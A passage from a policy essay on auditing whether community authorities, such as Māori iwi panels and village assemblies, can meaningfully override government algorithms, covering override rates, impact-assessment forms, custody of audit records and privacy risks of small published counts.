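A community authority may rarely override an automated system because it agrees with the system, defers to it, or never sees the cases on which they would disagree. An auditor cannot tell which reason applies from the override rate alone. Villages in Niger, for example, approved lists almost unanimously, which could have been agreement or deference.

One way to tell these situations apart is to give a second panel from the same community copies of some files without the system's output, then count how often the panel's decisions differ from that output. The second panel should also decide a sample of cases that the agency never sent. The figures in this table are invented.

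| Housing committee | Routing rate | Override rate | Second panel differs from the system: cases sent | Second panel differs from the system: cases not sent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 4% | 5% | None to check | Agreement |
| B | 100% | 4% | 30% | None to check | Deference |
| C | 33% | 4% | 5% | 40% | Exclusion |

Committee B probably needs to see the files before the score, or more time with them. More time would not help Committee C, because the agency is withholding the cases that matter. Exclusion can also be part of the system's design, as it was for the assemblies in Uttar Pradesh. If officials present only the names on a list and nobody records the missing families, the override rate can't include them.

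Small committees need particular care. If a committee would override a quarter of cases in the long run, the chance that it overrides none of its first eight is

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

An auditor who saw no overrides in eight cases would have little reason to suspect that the committee was deferring to the automated system. An agency also should not set a target for the override rate, because the committee might start overriding good decisions to meet it.

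### What impact-assessment forms leave out

Some governments require or encourage agencies to complete a form before they start using an algorithm. A good form could specify which records the agency will keep about a community's decisions.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, and publish the results. Most of the questions are multiple choice. A department must state whether people can override the system, whether the system logs overrides, and whether the audit trail identifies the authorised decision-maker. These questions are useful, but a department can answer yes to all of them even if only its own employees can override the system.

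The answers also affect how strictly the government regulates the system. The form's score places a system at one of four impact levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Under the scoring rules as of 2024, a department that earned at least 80% of the available points for safeguards could reduce the system's impact score by 15%. With that reduction, a system that scored 55% of the maximum would fall to about 47%, and from the third level to the second. Logging overrides earns some of the safeguard points, so it could help a department qualify for a level that doesn't require a person to make the final decision.

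The toolkit for New Zealand's voluntary Algorithm Charter starts with a short check of whether an algorithm needs a full assessment. The full questionnaire covers human oversight and partnership with Māori as separate topics. An agency could describe its own staff under the first and a consultation meeting under the second, even if no Māori body could override a decision. Agencies have published few if any completed assessments, so it is hard to know whether this happens.

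Either form would be more useful to a community authority with four more questions:

- Which body outside the agency can replace the system's output, and in which cases?
- What happens if that body doesn't reply in time?
- Can it add a case that the system missed?
- What were the routing, override and compliance rates last year?

The last question would require the agency to update the form every year. An assessment completed before launch records only what the agency intends to do.

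### Assessing algorithms by Māori principles

*Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (2023) treats an algorithm as one way of using data, and applies principles for Māori control of data to algorithms. The principles cover control, consent, redress, collective privacy, and where an algorithm's outputs are stored and who may use them. The paper also sets out a method for assessing an algorithm against these principles.

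These principles cover more than the seven records do. An agency could send every case to an iwi's panel on time and obey every decision, yet have trained its model on Māori data without permission. The records would show full compliance and would not reveal the lack of consent. An agency could also get an iwi's consent to use its data and then ignore the iwi's decisions. An audit of community authority has to check both consent to data use and compliance with decisions.

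Researchers have apparently applied the framework to some algorithms that New Zealand's government was already using. *Assessing Indigenous Sovereignty in Operationalized Algorithmic Systems* (Brown, Rickus-Graham and Ritchie, 2025), a conference abstract, announces insights and results from this work but doesn't name the algorithms or give the results, so readers can't tell from it whether any agency changed a system afterwards. *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems* offers guidance on putting Māori principles into practice when agencies design and run such systems, but it doesn't assess one.

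An agency may have good reasons to keep some of the results private, such as protecting the data of the people concerned. It could still publish the name of the algorithm, who assessed it, which principles it failed and what the agency intends to do.

### Who keeps the audit data

The agency keeps the audit records by default because they are in its software. A developer could use a panel's recorded decisions and reasons to train a model that replaces the panel, so the agreement should let the agency use the records only for audit unless the authority consents to another use.

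The community can't be the only keeper either. If the authority holds the sole record of its replies, the agency can claim that it never received them. It seems better to divide the records:

| Record | Agency | Community authority | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number and dates | Keeps a copy | Keeps a copy | Sees all |
| Membership list | Sees only the answer for each case | Keeps it | Sees a sample, at the authority's office |
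| Decision | Keeps a copy | Keeps a copy | Sees all |
| Reasons for the person affected | Keeps a copy | Keeps a copy | Sees a sample |
| Notes of the panel's discussion | No access | Keeps them | No access, unless the authority agrees |
| Final action | Keeps it | Receives a copy | Sees all, and checks a sample with the people affected |

An automatic receipt for every notice and reply would settle most arguments about deadlines. The agency and the community authority should appoint the auditor together and pay for the audit from a fund that neither can cut alone. The auditor would check both sides' records, since a panel can also lose its minutes or send a decision late.

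### When small numbers identify people

PMAY-G protects its money by making much of its information public. Each finished house must display the owner's name, social category and grant amount, along with the name of the owner's father or husband, though 82% of the houses that auditors visited in Uttar Pradesh lacked these details. In Jammu and Kashmir, social auditors may read the waiting list aloud in the village and must put videos of the assemblies online. Their questionnaire covers private loans, interest rates and financial stress, and they must disclose to residents all the records and information they receive from officials.

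Publishing the grant reveals little that neighbours couldn't guess from seeing the new house, though publishing a family's debts would reveal more. Publishing child protection cases in the same way would be cruel, because revealing even that a panel heard a case can harm a family.

Removing names doesn't keep people anonymous in a small community. If a Nation of 300 people reports one child-protection case this year and one override, most members will know whose case it was and what the panel decided. A common remedy is to hide any count below, say, ten, but readers can sometimes work out the missing number. Suppose an agency reports a total of 40 cases across three communities, with 22 in the first and 15 in the second. Readers can work out that the third had three, so the agency has to hide another of these figures as well.

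Frequent reports leak information in a similar way. If a running total rises from 11 overrides in March to 12 in June, anyone who knows which family went before the panel in May can guess the result.

New Zealand's statistics agency often protects small counts by randomly rounding them to a multiple of three. This works well for a census but badly for an override rate. If a panel overrides one of six decisions, the true rate is 17%. Rounding changes the one override to zero or three, so the published rate is either 0% or 50%.

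Combining several years is usually better. A panel that decides six cases a year could publish one rate for five years, based on 30 cases, while the auditor checks the individual cases in private every year. Publishing less often delays public warning of a problem, so the auditor should be able to announce at any time, without publishing the numbers, that the agency has failed to send cases to the panel or carry out its decisions.

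Some figures can harm a community even if they identify nobody. A report that an agency's software flagged 40% of a Nation's families might lead a landlord to turn away every family from that Nation. This concern underlies the Māori principle of collective privacy, and is a reason for the Nation to see the figures before publication and decide how to present them. But neither the Nation nor the agency should be able to suppress the agency's compliance rate, because it measures the agency's conduct and members need it to judge whether their own authority's decisions are having any effect.
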